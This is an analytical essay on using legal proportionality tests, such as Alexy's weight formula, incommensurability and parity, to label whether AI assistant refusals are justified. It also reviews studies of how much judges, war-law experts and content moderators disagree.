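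The philosopher Ruth Chang extends the reply to harder cases. Mozart and Picasso were creative in such different ways that comparing them seems impossible, but Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad painter. Suppose the painter improves in tiny steps until he is as creative as Picasso. It seems implausible that any one step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Picasso must be comparable.

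Urbina answers that lopsided cases rest on intuition alone, and asks for an account of how people put such different values on one scale. Ríos Carrillo thinks Chang's chain of small steps shifts the burden back to Urbina. The chain is less secure than that, because it resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, although removing enough grains does. But the lopsided cases are enough to answer the blanket claim. Urbina accepts that people can choose reasonably between values with no common scale, so the disagreement is about the close cases.

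### No determinate answer

The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott grants that some cases are clear. His chapter, *Proportionality and Incommensurability* (2014), is among the critical works Ríos Carrillo examines. One of Endicott's examples is whether a patch of turquoise is bluer than a patch of navy. If the turquoise is almost green, the navy is clearly bluer. When the turquoise is less green, there is a range of shades in which neither patch is definitely bluer and the two aren't equally blue either, because blueness depends on hue, saturation and brightness together.

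Endicott's legal example is *Quila*, a British case about a rule that refused marriage visas unless both partners were at least 21. The government wanted to deter forced marriages, but the rule also kept genuine young couples apart. It would have been clearly disproportionate if it had deterred hardly anyone and seriously harmed family life, and clearly proportionate if it had prevented many forced marriages with almost no harm to other couples. Endicott thinks that between these extremes, a judge could know every fact and still have no conclusive reason to decide either way. He still defends giving judges the power to decide, because a legal system may need someone to do it.

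Ríos Carrillo objects that such a decision settles what happens to the couple but not which interest mattered more. That is a problem for courts, which present their decisions as correct and not just as a way to end the argument. It is less of a problem for a company that labels refusals, because the company can adopt a rule for undetermined cases as long as it doesn't later describe the resulting labels as findings about which interest mattered more.

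Endicott's claim is the most plausible of the three because it explains both why the tobacco case seems easy and why *Quila* doesn't. Defenders of balancing hold a similar view. Borowski, following Alexy, endorses a "moderate thesis" on which balancing rationally establishes a single outcome in some cases but not all. It then matters how many cases are of each kind, and we can't work that out for refusals from legal philosophy.

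### Alexy's weight formula

Alexy's basic rule is that the more a measure sets back one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He turned this into a formula:

W(i,j) = [I(i) × W(i) × R(i)] / [I(j) × W(j) × R(j)]

In the teacher's case, *i* is her access to information and *j* is the protection of teenagers. I(i) is how seriously the refusal interferes with her access, and I(j) is the importance of the protection gained by refusing. Alexy scores each as 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). W(i) and W(j) are abstract weights, meaning the importance of each principle apart from this case. R(i) and R(j) are the reliability of the assumptions on each side, scored 1 if certain, ½ if plausible and ¼ if merely not evidently false.

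A result above 1 favours the teacher, so the refusal fails, while one below 1 favours the refusal. At exactly 1 there is a stalemate, and Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature, so a restriction it has already chosen stands.

If the abstract weights and reliability are the same on both sides, they cancel out and only the two grades remain. Three of the nine possible pairs of grades are ties.

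| Teacher's loss | Protection is light (1) | Protection is moderate (2) | Protection is serious (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | 1: tie | ½: refusal justified | ¼: refusal justified |
| Moderate (2) | 2: refusal not justified | 1: tie | ½: refusal justified |
| Serious (4) | 4: refusal not justified | 2: refusal not justified | 1: tie |

Suppose a rater grades the teacher's loss as moderate because she could find the information elsewhere, but only with some effort. He grades the extra protection as light because reply B contains no propaganda. The result is 2, so the refusal fails. A second rater also grades the loss as moderate, but she grades the protection as moderate too because she thinks a clear description of the methods would help recruiters. Her result is 1, a tie. A third rater grades the protection as moderate but the loss as light, and gets ½.

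Each rater differs from the previous one by a single grade, yet their verdicts go from rejecting the refusal to accepting it. If the project follows Alexy's rule for ties, the second rater's one-grade change reverses the verdict. The wording of the question can also reverse it. In a tie, the answer to both "Does the loss outweigh the protection?" and "Does the protection outweigh the loss?" is no, but a project would probably read the first no as accepting the refusal and the second as rejecting it.

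On a finer scale, ties make up a smaller share of the possible pairs. With *n* grades on each side, *n* of the *n*² pairs are ties, so Alexy's extended scale of nine grades has 9 ties among 81 pairs, or 11%, compared with 33% for three grades. Actual refusals could cluster anywhere in the table, so the share of them that are ties may differ. Raters may also find it much harder to apply nine grades consistently than three.

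### Whether the formula measures anything

In the simple version, only the order of the grades matters. Scoring them 1, 2 and 3 would give the same winners and ties as scoring them 1, 10 and 100. Borowski relies on this when he argues that balancing needs only a ranking. A court has to know that one side outweighs the other, but not by how much.

But besides ranking the losses and, separately, the protections, the rater must decide that a moderate loss to the teacher matches a moderate gain in protection. This is the comparison that the critics doubt, and calling both "moderate" assumes the rater has already made it.

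In the full version, an arbitrary choice of numbers can decide the case because, as Petersen objects, the formula multiplies and divides what are really ranks. For example, the teacher's loss might be moderate and its factual basis certain. The protection might be serious, but the assumption that refusing hinders recruiters might be only plausible, so that its reliability is ½.

| Scores for light, moderate, serious | Calculation | Result |
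|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 / (4 × ½) = 1 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 / (3 × ½) = 1.33 | Refusal not justified |
| 1, 3, 9 | 3 / (9 × ½) = 0.67 | Refusal justified |

Borowski replies that three grades are much closer to a ranking than to a measurement, and he quotes Alexy's statement that numbers can only illustrate an outcome. This is a good defence of the simple version but not of the full one, where the same judgments about the same teacher produce all three possible results.

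Raters using the full version can also easily count the same doubt twice. A rater who suspects that no recruiter would bother with reply B might grade the protection as light for that reason, then also mark the assumption behind it as only plausible. The result is then 2 / (1 × ½) = 4 instead of 2. If raters must give both answers, the guideline should specify which one reflects doubts about likelihood.

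Chapman (2013), in *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Defeasibility*, tries to avoid a common unit by comparing the proportion of each value that a decision satisfies. A rater could estimate roughly what share of the teacher's question is answered by reply B. It is much less clear what would count as full protection from recruitment, and Petersen notes a similar doubt in German scholarship about whether public aims have a maximum to measure against. Equal proportions also needn't matter equally, since losing half of something trivial is not as bad as losing half of something vital.

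The formula is therefore better understood as a way of recording judgments than of measuring values. Borowski describes it as "internal justification", which shows how a conclusion follows from its premises, while the premises need support from elsewhere. The record is still of some use for labelling, because when two raters reach opposite verdicts, a reader can tell from their grades whether they disagreed about the teacher's loss, the protection or the evidence.

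The grades are useful only if raters don't choose the verdict first and fill in the grades to match. A project could check this by having one group grade only the loss and another grade only the protection, with neither group giving a verdict. If their combined grades predict a third group's overall verdicts, the grades contain real information. If grades predict only the verdicts of the raters who gave them, they are probably rationalisations.

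### Parity

Chang distinguishes things that lack a common unit from things that can't be compared. She also argues that comparison has more possible results than better, worse and equal. Suppose a rater thinks neither the refusal nor reply B is better, and the company then improves reply B slightly by adding the number of a prevention helpline. If the rater still doesn't prefer reply B, the two weren't exactly equal, because a slight improvement to one of two equal replies should make it the better one.

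Chang calls this fourth relation parity. Two options are on a par when they differ in value but the difference favours neither. Ríos Carrillo thinks this happens in the hardest proportionality cases, and that balancing survives if its defenders stop assuming that one side must outweigh the other or both must weigh the same.

Parity doesn't correspond to the three ties in Alexy's table. Ríos Carrillo's example is a very low inheritance tax, which one person may regard as just, another as trivial and another as insulting, although all can see that the amount is small. The teacher might likewise lose little information but resent being treated as a suspected extremist. A project that computes "neither" from matching grades would miss such cases, and would count some cases as undetermined even though the rater has a view.

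When options are on a par, Chang thinks that a person can commit to one and so create a reason for choosing it, or can drift towards whichever option an existing consideration favours. Ríos Carrillo admits that creating reasons by an act of will may seem mysterious, but he finds it plausible for judges, who decide by voting. He leaves open how courts and legislatures should share the authority to make such commitments. The idea is less plausible for hired raters, who have no authority to commit the company to anything. The company wrote the labelling policy and has to answer for it, so it should probably make the commitment.

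Parity and Endicott's indeterminacy are difficult to tell apart from people's answers alone. A slightly bluer turquoise may still be neither bluer nor less blue than the navy, just as the slightly improved reply may still not beat the other one. Ríos Carrillo prefers parity because it lets judges give reasons in hard cases. A labelling team doesn't need to settle that dispute, because on both views a careful rater may be unable to give a more definite answer than "neither".

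### Doing without the weighing

Petersen suggests that the critique of balancing matters in practice only if there is a better alternative. One alternative, which Schlink proposed in 1976, is to keep the suitability and necessity steps and drop the final weighing. Raters would then have less to disagree about. But refusing the teacher's request would pass the test if it protected teenagers even slightly better than reply B, however much she lost. Raters who found this unacceptable would be tempted to say that reply B protects teenagers "equally well", which would bring a value judgment into the necessity step, where the question is supposed to be factual.

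Another option is the English *Wednesbury* test, named after a 1948 case, under which a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have made the decision. For refusals, raters would judge whether any reasonable company could have refused. They would probably answer yes almost every time, so the labels would contain very little information.

The most promising replacement is to weigh the interests once, in general terms, and turn the result into a rule. Petersen thinks this makes decisions more predictable. He quotes an example from the Pharmacy Case, where the court held that a restriction of that kind is generally justified only by provable or highly probable serious dangers to an exceptionally important public interest. A company could similarly decide that its assistant may explain recruitment methods to anyone, as long as it doesn't reproduce propaganda.

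Borowski objects that such a rule gives the wrong result when the circumstances point the other way, and leaves no room to correct it. The company's rule, for example, would cover a user who has just announced that he is recruiting, and adding an exception for him requires another weighing. Petersen similarly argues that Schauer's comparison of rights to armour of different strengths leaves open how to determine the armour's thickness without considering consequences.

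Even so, rules have an advantage in labelling that they may not have in court. The person who drafts the guideline does the weighing once, so raters don't have to repeat it hundreds of times. This should make labels more consistent, even if the drafter's judgment is no better than the raters'. The approach makes sense for common types of request, but raters will still need to do the weighing in unusual cases that nobody foresaw.

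### What each position predicts for raters

None of these writers was thinking about labelling, but their positions imply different patterns of disagreement.

| Position | Clear cases | Close cases | Same raters, some weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No common unit, but comparison is possible | Agreement | Some scatter, because comparisons are imprecise | Mostly stable, except in the closest cases |
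| No comparison is possible (the blanket claim) | Disagreement | Disagreement | Stable if raters follow settled preferences, erratic if they guess |
| The criterion is missing (Webber) | Some disagreement | Camps that apply different criteria | Stable until the guideline names a criterion |
| The answer is undetermined (Endicott) | Agreement | Scatter | Erratic |
| The options are on a par (Chang, Ríos Carrillo) | Agreement | "Neither", or camps if raters must choose and commit | Stable for raters who commit |
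| Ranked grades (Alexy) | Agreement | Ties, and reversals where grades differ | As stable as the grades |

Widespread scatter is the least likely pattern, because if raters couldn't compare at all, they should disagree even about requests for ready-to-send recruitment messages. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* found that experts with different politics responded alike to changes in the facts, which also counts against widespread scatter. It is harder to predict whether close cases will produce scatter or stable camps.

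A single round of labels can't show whether raters are guessing or belong to two camps that disagree. If ten raters split five against five over the teacher's request, 20 of the 45 possible pairs of raters agree, or 44%, whatever the reason for the split. In a second round, about five raters should change their answer if they were all guessing, but hardly anyone will if they belong to two camps.

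The right next step for a project depends on whether its raters are guessing or split into camps with different priorities. If they are guessing, hiring more of them mainly brings the vote closer to an even split, which at least shows that the case is close. If there are camps, the majority label depends on how many people from each camp the project happened to hire. Either the company then needs to decide which camp's priorities to follow, or the project needs to choose deliberately whose views the panel should represent.

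### Whether to allow "neither outweighs"

Raters should be able to answer "undetermined" at the balancing step. Suppose that 20% of the refusals that reach balancing are undetermined and that two raters agree perfectly on the rest. If they must choose a side, they will match on about half of the undetermined cases by luck, so their expected raw agreement is about 90%. Readers would take the missing 10% for mistakes. If raters could answer "undetermined", they could in principle match every time, although in practice they will disagree about where the undetermined range begins.

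A court can't easily use this answer, because two parties are waiting for a decision and, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin observed, judges justify their decisions by the reasons that support them. A rater has no parties waiting. The assistant still has to refuse or answer, but the company can choose a default for such cases and publish it. It could adopt Alexy's rule, which would let the refusal stand, or the opposite rule if it wanted to give users the benefit of the doubt. Either default is better than having raters pick a side at random and treating their picks as evidence.

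The main risk is that raters will choose "neither" to avoid thinking. They may also choose it because of other kinds of doubt. A rater who doesn't know whether recruiters use such summaries is unsure about a fact, and the guideline's burden-of-proof rule should resolve that doubt before balancing. "I can't tell from the information given" should therefore be a separate answer.

Raters who choose "neither" should also say which reply they would pick if they had to, so that the labels can be compared with those from a project that forces a choice. The project should store this second answer separately.

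Some requests should check that raters use "neither" properly. After a rater answers "neither" for the teacher, a later version could make reply B slightly better, and another could make it much better, for instance by removing every detail a recruiter could use. Under parity or indeterminacy, we would expect the rater to stick with "neither" after the slight improvement, but doing so after the large one suggests that the rater has stopped weighing. If careful raters still answer "neither" to most refusals of a certain type, the company should stop asking them about that type and write a rule for it.

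## How consistently courts and legal experts apply the test

Judges have more training and more time per case than labelling teams, and some courts have applied proportionality tests for over sixty years. Their record gives a rough idea of how much agreement a company can hope for. Their consistency is hard to measure because two courts almost never decide the same case independently. Researchers infer inconsistency from split votes, from cases that two levels of a court decided differently, or from how often claims succeed before different judges who are randomly assigned similar cases. A few researchers have instead given invented cases to judges and other experts.

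### Split votes

Judges who sit together read the same file and hear the same arguments, so a dissent shows that the case itself leaves room for disagreement. In 2017 the 17-judge Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled on whether courts in Bosnia and Herzegovina had violated Article 10, the right to freedom of expression, by protecting a public servant's reputation in a defamation dispute. Inforrm, a blog on media law, reports that 11 judges found no violation and six disagreed.

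We can treat these judges as raters and measure agreement as the share of pairs who voted the same way. Seventeen judges form 136 pairs. The 11 in the majority make 55 matching pairs and the six dissenters make 15, so 70 of the 136 pairs agree, or 51%. The closest possible vote, nine to eight, would have given 47%. In another Article 10 case, *Bédat v. Switzerland* (2016), the Grand Chamber divided 15 to 2, which gives 78%.

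Two votes are too few to estimate a dissent rate, and dissent rates are easy to misread. The usual figure is the share of cases with at least one dissent, which rises with the number of judges. If every judge had an independent 5% chance of dissenting, a bench of seven would split in 30% of cases and a bench of 17 in 58%. The share of pairs of judges who vote the same way is a better basis for comparing courts, but it can't be calculated for courts that publish no dissents, such as the Court of Justice of the European Union.

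Judges deliberate before they vote, and some may join a majority they would not have chosen alone, so the published vote probably understates their initial disagreement. But easy cases rarely reach a Grand Chamber, so its votes may overstate how much judges disagree across all cases. The vote is also only on the outcome, so it doesn't show whether the dissenters disagreed with the majority about necessity, balancing or some point outside the test.

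### The same case at two levels

*Bédat*, which concerned the criminal conviction of a Swiss journalist, is also an example of the second method. A Chamber, which normally has seven judges, found a violation of Article 10, but the Grand Chamber then found none. In *The Grand Chamber strikes again by finding no violation*, Voorhoof (2016) groups the judgment with five earlier ones in which the Grand Chamber found no violation of Article 10, all of which he describes as highly controversial.

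A reversal like this is in one respect stronger evidence of inconsistency than a split vote, because the outcome depended on which group of judges decided last. If the 17 judges in the Bosnian case had sat in random panels of seven and voted as they did, about one panel in seven would have had a majority for the other side. For panels of three, a common size in labelling projects, the figure is 27%. In *Bédat*, only two of the 17 judges favoured finding a violation, so no panel of seven could have found one, and chance selection from that group can't explain the reversal. Either the Chamber included judges with different views, or the argument or some judges' minds changed between the two hearings.

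The main weakness of comparing Chamber and Grand Chamber decisions is that the Grand Chamber knows what the Chamber decided, hears fresh argument and can change the court's approach. If it deliberately adopts a stricter or more lenient standard, the two decisions can differ without either chamber applying its standard inconsistently. Voorhoof's line of cases might suggest that the Grand Chamber has a settled preference, but he picked them because they were controversial.

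A single reversal also doesn't show how often a Chamber and the Grand Chamber disagree. To measure that, a researcher would have to collect every Article 10 case that both decided on its merits and count how many outcomes differ. The resulting rate would cover only a small and unusual group of cases, because the losing party must ask for a second hearing and the Grand Chamber accepts only cases that raise serious questions. It would be a poor estimate of how often two Chambers would disagree about a routine complaint.

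### Judges assigned by chance

The third method compares how often appeals succeed before different judges, so it doesn't need two decisions on the same case. If a court assigns appeals more or less at random, every judge receives a similar mix over time, and large differences in success rates must come from the judges.

Gertsch (2021), in *Rights in Action*, applied this to 12,847 verdicts of the Swiss Federal Administrative Court in social security, immigration and asylum cases, so his findings concern judging in general and not proportionality as such. Some judges upheld appeals much more often than others in asylum and social security cases, but judges differed little in immigration cases. A judge's political party was reliably linked to these differences only in asylum cases. Swiss federal judges in practice have to join a party, and they stand for re-election every six years, so political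 influence would be less surprising there than in most European courts.

Success rates give only a range for how often judges would disagree. Suppose one judge upholds 10% of appeals and another upholds 30% of a similar set. On the same cases, they would disagree at least 20% of the time, because the second judge would uphold another 20 in every 100 even if she upheld every appeal that the first did. If they never upheld the same appeal, they would disagree 40% of the time.

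Judges can uphold appeals at the same rate and still disagree about which ones to uphold. Two judges who each uphold 20% of appeals may agree on every case, or they may uphold entirely different appeals and disagree on 40% of cases. Gertsch's result for immigration law therefore rules out large differences in overall leniency, but it leaves open whether the judges would have upheld the same appeals. Similarly, raters on a labelling team who each mark about one refusal in ten as unjustified may be marking different refusals.

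Gertsch can't determine why judges varied more in some areas than in others. He argues that variation tends to increase when the facts are uncertain, when no higher court can reverse the decision, when judges have many cases, and when colleagues find it hard to coordinate. Most labelling projects meet all of these conditions. Raters can't check whether someone who claims to be a teacher is one. They often work alone and quickly, and there is little chance that anyone will overturn their answers.

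He proposes that the court either form each panel in stages or mix political parties on it, so that colleagues check the judge in charge of a case more closely. A labelling team could copy the second idea by having raters who are known to differ in strictness judge the same requests. A majority label would then depend less on who happened to be available, although measured agreement within each panel would fall.

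### Comparing constitutional courts

Studies that compare courts across countries mostly describe how judges reason and do not count how often they agree. A recent example is *The Principle of Proportionality in Asia, Europe, and North America* (Imparato, Pfersmann and Giorgini Pignatiello, 2026), a collection on constitutional review during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments in many countries imposed lockdowns, curfews and digital surveillance within a short period, so their courts faced fairly similar problems.

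In their introduction, the editors describe proportionality review as highly discretionary and variable from case to case because constitutions don't fix its criteria in advance. They report that German and Canadian courts and the European Court of Human Rights generally followed the steps in order during the pandemic. Courts in some countries with weaker constitutional review invoked proportionality but deferred to the government in practice, and others delayed or avoided ruling. Reliance on official data and expertise could also shift the burden of justification from the state to the person bringing the complaint.

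As with raters, such a shift can change the verdict even when the steps stay the same. Beyond that, the comparison is weak evidence of how reliable the test is, because it provides no agreement figures. The courts also faced different constitutions, infection rates and evidence, so two courts that reach opposite verdicts on a curfew may both be right about their own country.

Cross-country comparisons have the same selection problem as other studies of court records. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) point out in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* that researchers see only the cases that people litigate. Parties are less likely to take a hopeless case to court, so close cases make up a larger share of the record than of everyday disputes. They add that studies of political bias often fail to separate a judge's private politics from moral judgments that the law itself requires. The distinction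 is especially hard to draw in balancing, which openly requires such judgments.

### Experts with the same two cases

An experiment avoids these problems by giving everyone the same facts. The most informative one on balancing is about war. International humanitarian law prohibits an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) tested how reliably people apply this rule. Its participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

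Every participant read about a state defending itself against an unjustified invasion. Its army had a brief opportunity to strike the enemy's general headquarters, which had considerable strategic value, or a fairly small air base, which had some tactical value. Both targets were next to densely populated areas. The researchers specified that no attack causing less harm would achieve the same advantage. Participants therefore did not have to judge necessity, and the experiment comes close to isolating the balancing step.

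Participants first decided whether each target was legitimate. Those who thought it was could then allow the attack only if it killed no civilians, allow it for almost any number of civilian deaths, name the most civilian deaths they would accept, or say they couldn't give a reasoned answer. The table covers those who named a number. The "middle half" leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, and the last two columns are calculated from the figures before them.

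| Target and group | Answers | Median | Middle half | Width of middle half ÷ median | Top of middle half ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters: academics | 66 | 125 | 50–500 | 3.6 | 10 |
| Headquarters: officers | 99 | 50 | 30–200 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| Headquarters: public | 196 | 47.5 | 10–100 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Air base: academics | 69 | 50 | 15–100 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Air base: officers | 99 | 50 | 20–100 | 1.6 | 5 |
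| Air base: public | 160 | 40 | 12–100 | 2.2 | 8.3 |

The academics' answers about the headquarters still differ by a factor of ten when we discard half of them. The mean was 2,027, far above the median of 125, because a few academics gave very large numbers.

The experts nevertheless understood the principle. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they accepted more deaths for the more valuable target. The public's answers showed no statistically significant difference between the targets. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), the journal article on the same experiment, concludes that experts were sensitive to the relevant factors but failed to converge. This conclusion is consistent with the experiment on 331 lawyers and legal academics, who also responded to changes in the facts.

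### How large the disagreement is

Statman and colleagues divided the interquartile range of the answers by the median and proposed 1 as the highest acceptable value. They calculated this ratio separately for American and other experts, and no group met the threshold for either target. Non-American academics came closest, with 1.15 for the headquarters, and American officers were furthest away, with 5.43 for the same target.

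The threshold is a working convention, and the measure is debatable. The disagreement is large by both the fifth and sixth columns of the table, but they compare the groups differently. By the fifth, the public agreed about the headquarters much more than the experts did. By the sixth, the public agreed no more than the academics and less than the officers. The sixth column seems more appropriate, because the difference between 10 and 100 deaths probably matters more to most people than the difference between 410 and 500.

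The table also leaves out most of the participants. Only 66 of the 289 academics named a number for the headquarters. The others gave a different kind of answer or none, and some had already rejected the target as illegitimate. This is the problem of raters who stop at different steps. It probably makes the experts look more united here than they were, since someone who would accept no deaths disagrees with everyone in the table.

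Asking for a number, however, exposes more disagreement than asking for a verdict would. More than three quarters of the academics and officers in the table set a limit of five or higher, so they would allow the attack on the air base if it would kill five civilians. If it would kill 50, roughly half would allow it, and two experts picked at random would agree only about half the time. Above 100 deaths, at least three quarters would forbid it, and two experts would agree at least 62% of the time. The same people can therefore look reliable or unreliable depending on which cases a researcher chooses.

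In a reply to their commentators, two of the researchers similarly argue that experts converge in extreme cases, and that the drafters of the law may have had only such cases in mind when they prohibited "excessive" harm. *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a philosophical article about the experiment, concludes more harshly that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. That seems right for the wide middle range of cases but too strong for the extremes. The agreement in extreme cases also counts against the blanket form of the incommensurability objection, which implies disagreement everywhere.

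### Why the experts disagreed

Answers differed more by nationality than by professional background. Lawyers, philosophers and political scientists gave similar answers, as did officers with and without combat experience. American academics and officers accepted more civilian deaths than their foreign counterparts and disagreed more among themselves. The researchers observe that Israeli and American officers learn the same legal requirement but apply it differently, and they attribute this to national or military culture.

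Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar who responds to the findings in the same report, suggests that the experts disagreed because the rule is vague, they had conflicting moral intuitions about killing civilians, and they estimated the military advantage differently. The scenarios left room for different estimates because they stated that nobody could predict exactly how either attack would affect the war or the number of lives lost. One expert might have thought that destroying the headquarters would end the war within a week, and another that a deputy would take over by the evening. These experts could set very different limits on civilian deaths even if they valued lives identically.

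The spread therefore mixes disagreement about values with disagreement about facts, and nobody can separate them afterwards. A better version would tell participants how many lives the attack would save, or ask them to estimate the number before naming a limit. Kremnitzer similarly recommends that real decisions translate the military advantage into lives saved as far as possible. For refusals, a rater could first estimate how much reply B would help a recruiter, then weigh that against the teacher's loss.

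Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, emphasizes values. In an interview on the Israel Democracy Institute's website, he describes the missing piece as a coefficient that would convert military value into a permitted number of deaths. The researchers had hoped experts would help them find it, but the experts couldn't.

JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) notes that the law does not define "excessive", while military manuals set out step-by-step procedures, and some even give maximum ratios. A fixed ratio would make officers' answers much more consistent, but if it were badly chosen, they would all make the same mistake.

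Kremnitzer proposes mock trials as a substitute for the missing case law. The equivalent for labelling is to have raters study worked examples with reasons before they begin. This seems more promising than a fixed ratio because refusals differ in too many ways for one number to cover. Someone with the authority to decide which refusals are proportionate would still need to write the examples.

### Resistance to irrelevant details

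Statman and colleagues also varied three details that should not have mattered: the order of the two targets, whether the attack was in the past or the future, and whether the text mentioned an estimate of about 30 civilian deaths. The last tests for anchoring, the tendency to give answers close to a number one has just seen. They conclude that academics and the public were open to such influences but officers were not.

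The evidence for this contrast is weak. The experiment tested three details in each of three groups, and only two of the nine tests were significant even at the lenient 10% level, when chance alone would produce about one. Those two were the order of the targets for academics and past versus future for the public. The officers' results are also too imprecise to rule out an anchoring effect as large as the one estimated for academics. The experiment is convincing evidence of the spread of answers, but its ranking of the groups by susceptibility to bias needs another test.

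In *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis* (2022, revised 2025), van Aaken and Sarel tested whether wording alone changes verdicts by presenting legal cases in different framings to administrative judges, law students and students of other subjects. Framing had minimal effect on the judges when they applied the proportionality test. Comparing them with the students, van Aaken and Sarel conclude that legal training and expertise protect against such biases. The same judges were still susceptible to other behavioural effects in decisions unrelated to proportionality, so this protection seems to depend on the task.

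This is encouraging evidence that judges decide consistently when a case is reworded, but it is almost no evidence that they agree with each other. Suppose 100 judges read a case in one wording and another 100 read it in a different wording, and 50 in each group call the restriction proportionate. The framing effect would be zero, but two judges who read the same wording would agree only about half the time.

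### Resistance to politics

Kahan and colleagues tested whether political values distort legal reasoning. They gave 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public two statutory interpretation problems, one about littering and one about disclosure. They had designed both problems to trigger unconscious political bias in ordinary people, and neither involved a proportionality test.

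The public's answers followed their cultural values, but judges with very different outlooks converged on the same results. These judges were as divided as the public over climate change and the legalisation of marijuana. Practising lawyers showed a similar consensus, while law students were only modestly less biased than the public.

Research teams often use law students, who are cheaper and easier to find than lawyers, to annotate legal arguments or grade legal analyses. If Kahan and colleagues are right, a few years of law school don't provide the professional judgment that protects lawyers and judges. The lawyers did as well as the judges, so teams that want this protection could hire practicing lawyers.

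It is less clear that the protection extends to balancing. Lawyers share conventions for interpreting the words of a statute, but in the balancing step they must decide which of two interests matters more. The experts on war had also spent years in their professions, yet their answers differed sharply by nationality. Perhaps training removes group differences only where the law gives professionals a shared basis for their answers. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this. For example, the experts in one were judges and lawyers, and those in the other were academics and officers.

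### How the results fit together

Consistency is more than one quality, so these findings can all be true. For example, two raters might judge refusals like the teacher's. One accepts turning away up to ten genuine teachers to hinder one recruiter, and the other accepts up to a hundred. Both raise their limit if the extremist group is more dangerous, so both are sensitive to the facts. Neither changes her answer because of the request's wording or the group's politics. But if the refusal turns away about 50 teachers for every recruiter, they will disagree every time.

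Better training would not help this pair, because both already apply the method well. The company has to either state in the guideline roughly where the line lies or accept that the label depends on which of them it asks. Training would help raters who ignore relevant facts or react to wording, and the experiments suggest that experience makes a real difference there. A team should therefore find out which kind of inconsistency it has before paying for legal experts.

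Statman and colleagues asked each participant about each target only once, so their results can't show whether the answers reflect settled limits of this kind or guesses. The differences between countries, though, suggest that at least some of the variation in answers is stable.

### From invented cases to real ones

Participants who judge a short written case, or vignette, hear no opposing lawyers, read no precedents and face no appeal. They usually don't discuss the case with colleagues or write down their reasons. Most of these omissions probably make them less consistent than they would be in court. Case selection probably has the opposite effect, because researchers can choose easy cases while courts receive many hard ones.

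*Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a review of research on judges, argues that only fairly realistic experiments, especially those with real judges, plausibly apply to real courts. Most of the evidence shows that lay people behave very differently from judges in specifically legal tasks. By that standard, van Aaken and Sarel's experiment is the most relevant to courts, because it had judges apply the proportionality test. Kahan and colleagues also studied judges, but on a different task. Statman and colleagues studied the last step of the test without judges and used only two scenarios.

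The review also notes that showing politics or framing has little influence on judges doesn't show that the law has much, because a large part of the variation usually remains unexplained and could come from either source. It reports that the few experiments that measured the law's influence directly found it "puzzlingly weak". If changing a legal rule does little to change what judges decide, changing a sentence in a company's guideline may not change what raters do, so the company should test the old and new wording on the same requests.

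The artificial conditions of a vignette are less of a drawback for labelling, though. A rater also reads a short text alone, hears no argument and moves on to the next case within minutes, so her situation is closer to that of Statman's participants than to that of a judge in Strasbourg. The low agreement among the experts on war may therefore be a better guide to the balancing step in labelling than the 15–2 vote in *Bédat*, but civilian deaths and unanswered questions differ too much to expect the same amount of disagreement.

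Courts and raters may both know how a decision turned out when they judge it, a problem that experiments can examine well. Someone who investigates a military strike must consider only what the commander could have known at the time, but usually knows the outcome. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, gave vignettes about military decisions to lay people, legal experts and people with field experience. A company that reviews a refusal after a complaint or a news story puts its raters in the same position as the investigator. If they know that the user was a teacher, the refusal will look worse than it did when the assistant had only her claim to go on. The company can avoid this by showing raters only the information the assistant had.

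## How much content moderation raters disagree

Content moderation researchers routinely have several people label the same post independently, so they can measure agreement directly. Court records lack these repeated judgments of the same case. Moderation is also closer to refusal labelling than judging is, because a moderation rater reads a short text and applies a company's policy. However, the rater decides whether a post breaks the rules, not whether an assistant should have answered.

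### Half a million tweets

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) audited how Twitter enforced its hate speech policy. For the audit, 36 trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Three people labelled each tweet as hateful (an attack on a protected group, such as a religion or nationality), offensive (abuse without such a target) or neutral. Two people then sorted the tweets that a majority had labelled hateful into violent and non-violent. For 300,000 of the tweets, three people also recorded whether the text was a scam or adult content.

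Fleiss' kappa was 0.50 for the three-way question across all samples. The table separates the samples by language and by country.

| Question | Average kappa, eight languages | Range across languages | Average kappa, four English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, offensive or neutral | 0.47 | 0.36–0.65 | 0.57 |
| Violent or non-violent hate | 0.67 | 0.45–0.79 | 0.49 |
| Scam or not | 0.25 | 0.13–0.39 | 0.33 |
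| Adult content or not | 0.71 | 0.56–0.92 | 0.53 |

These raters had training and a detailed written policy, so a kappa of about 0.5 wouldn't be surprising for a team that labels refusals with similar care. But a majority of raters called at most 314 tweets hateful in any sample of 45,000, so the three-way figure probably reflects mainly how well they separated offensive tweets from neutral ones, rather than how well they agreed on hate.

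Agreement may also have differed between the samples because each had its own three raters. On the three-way question, kappa was 0.42 for the English-language sample and 0.64 for the American one, but on violence the English-language sample had the higher kappa, at 0.66 compared with 0.39.

### Why the category matters so much

Raters agreed more than 97% of the time on both scams and adult content, but average kappa was only 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content. When a label is rare, kappa is almost the same as specific agreement, which is how often a second rater applies the label when the first one does. So when one rater flagged a scam, another flagged it too only about one time in four, compared with about seven times in ten for adult content.

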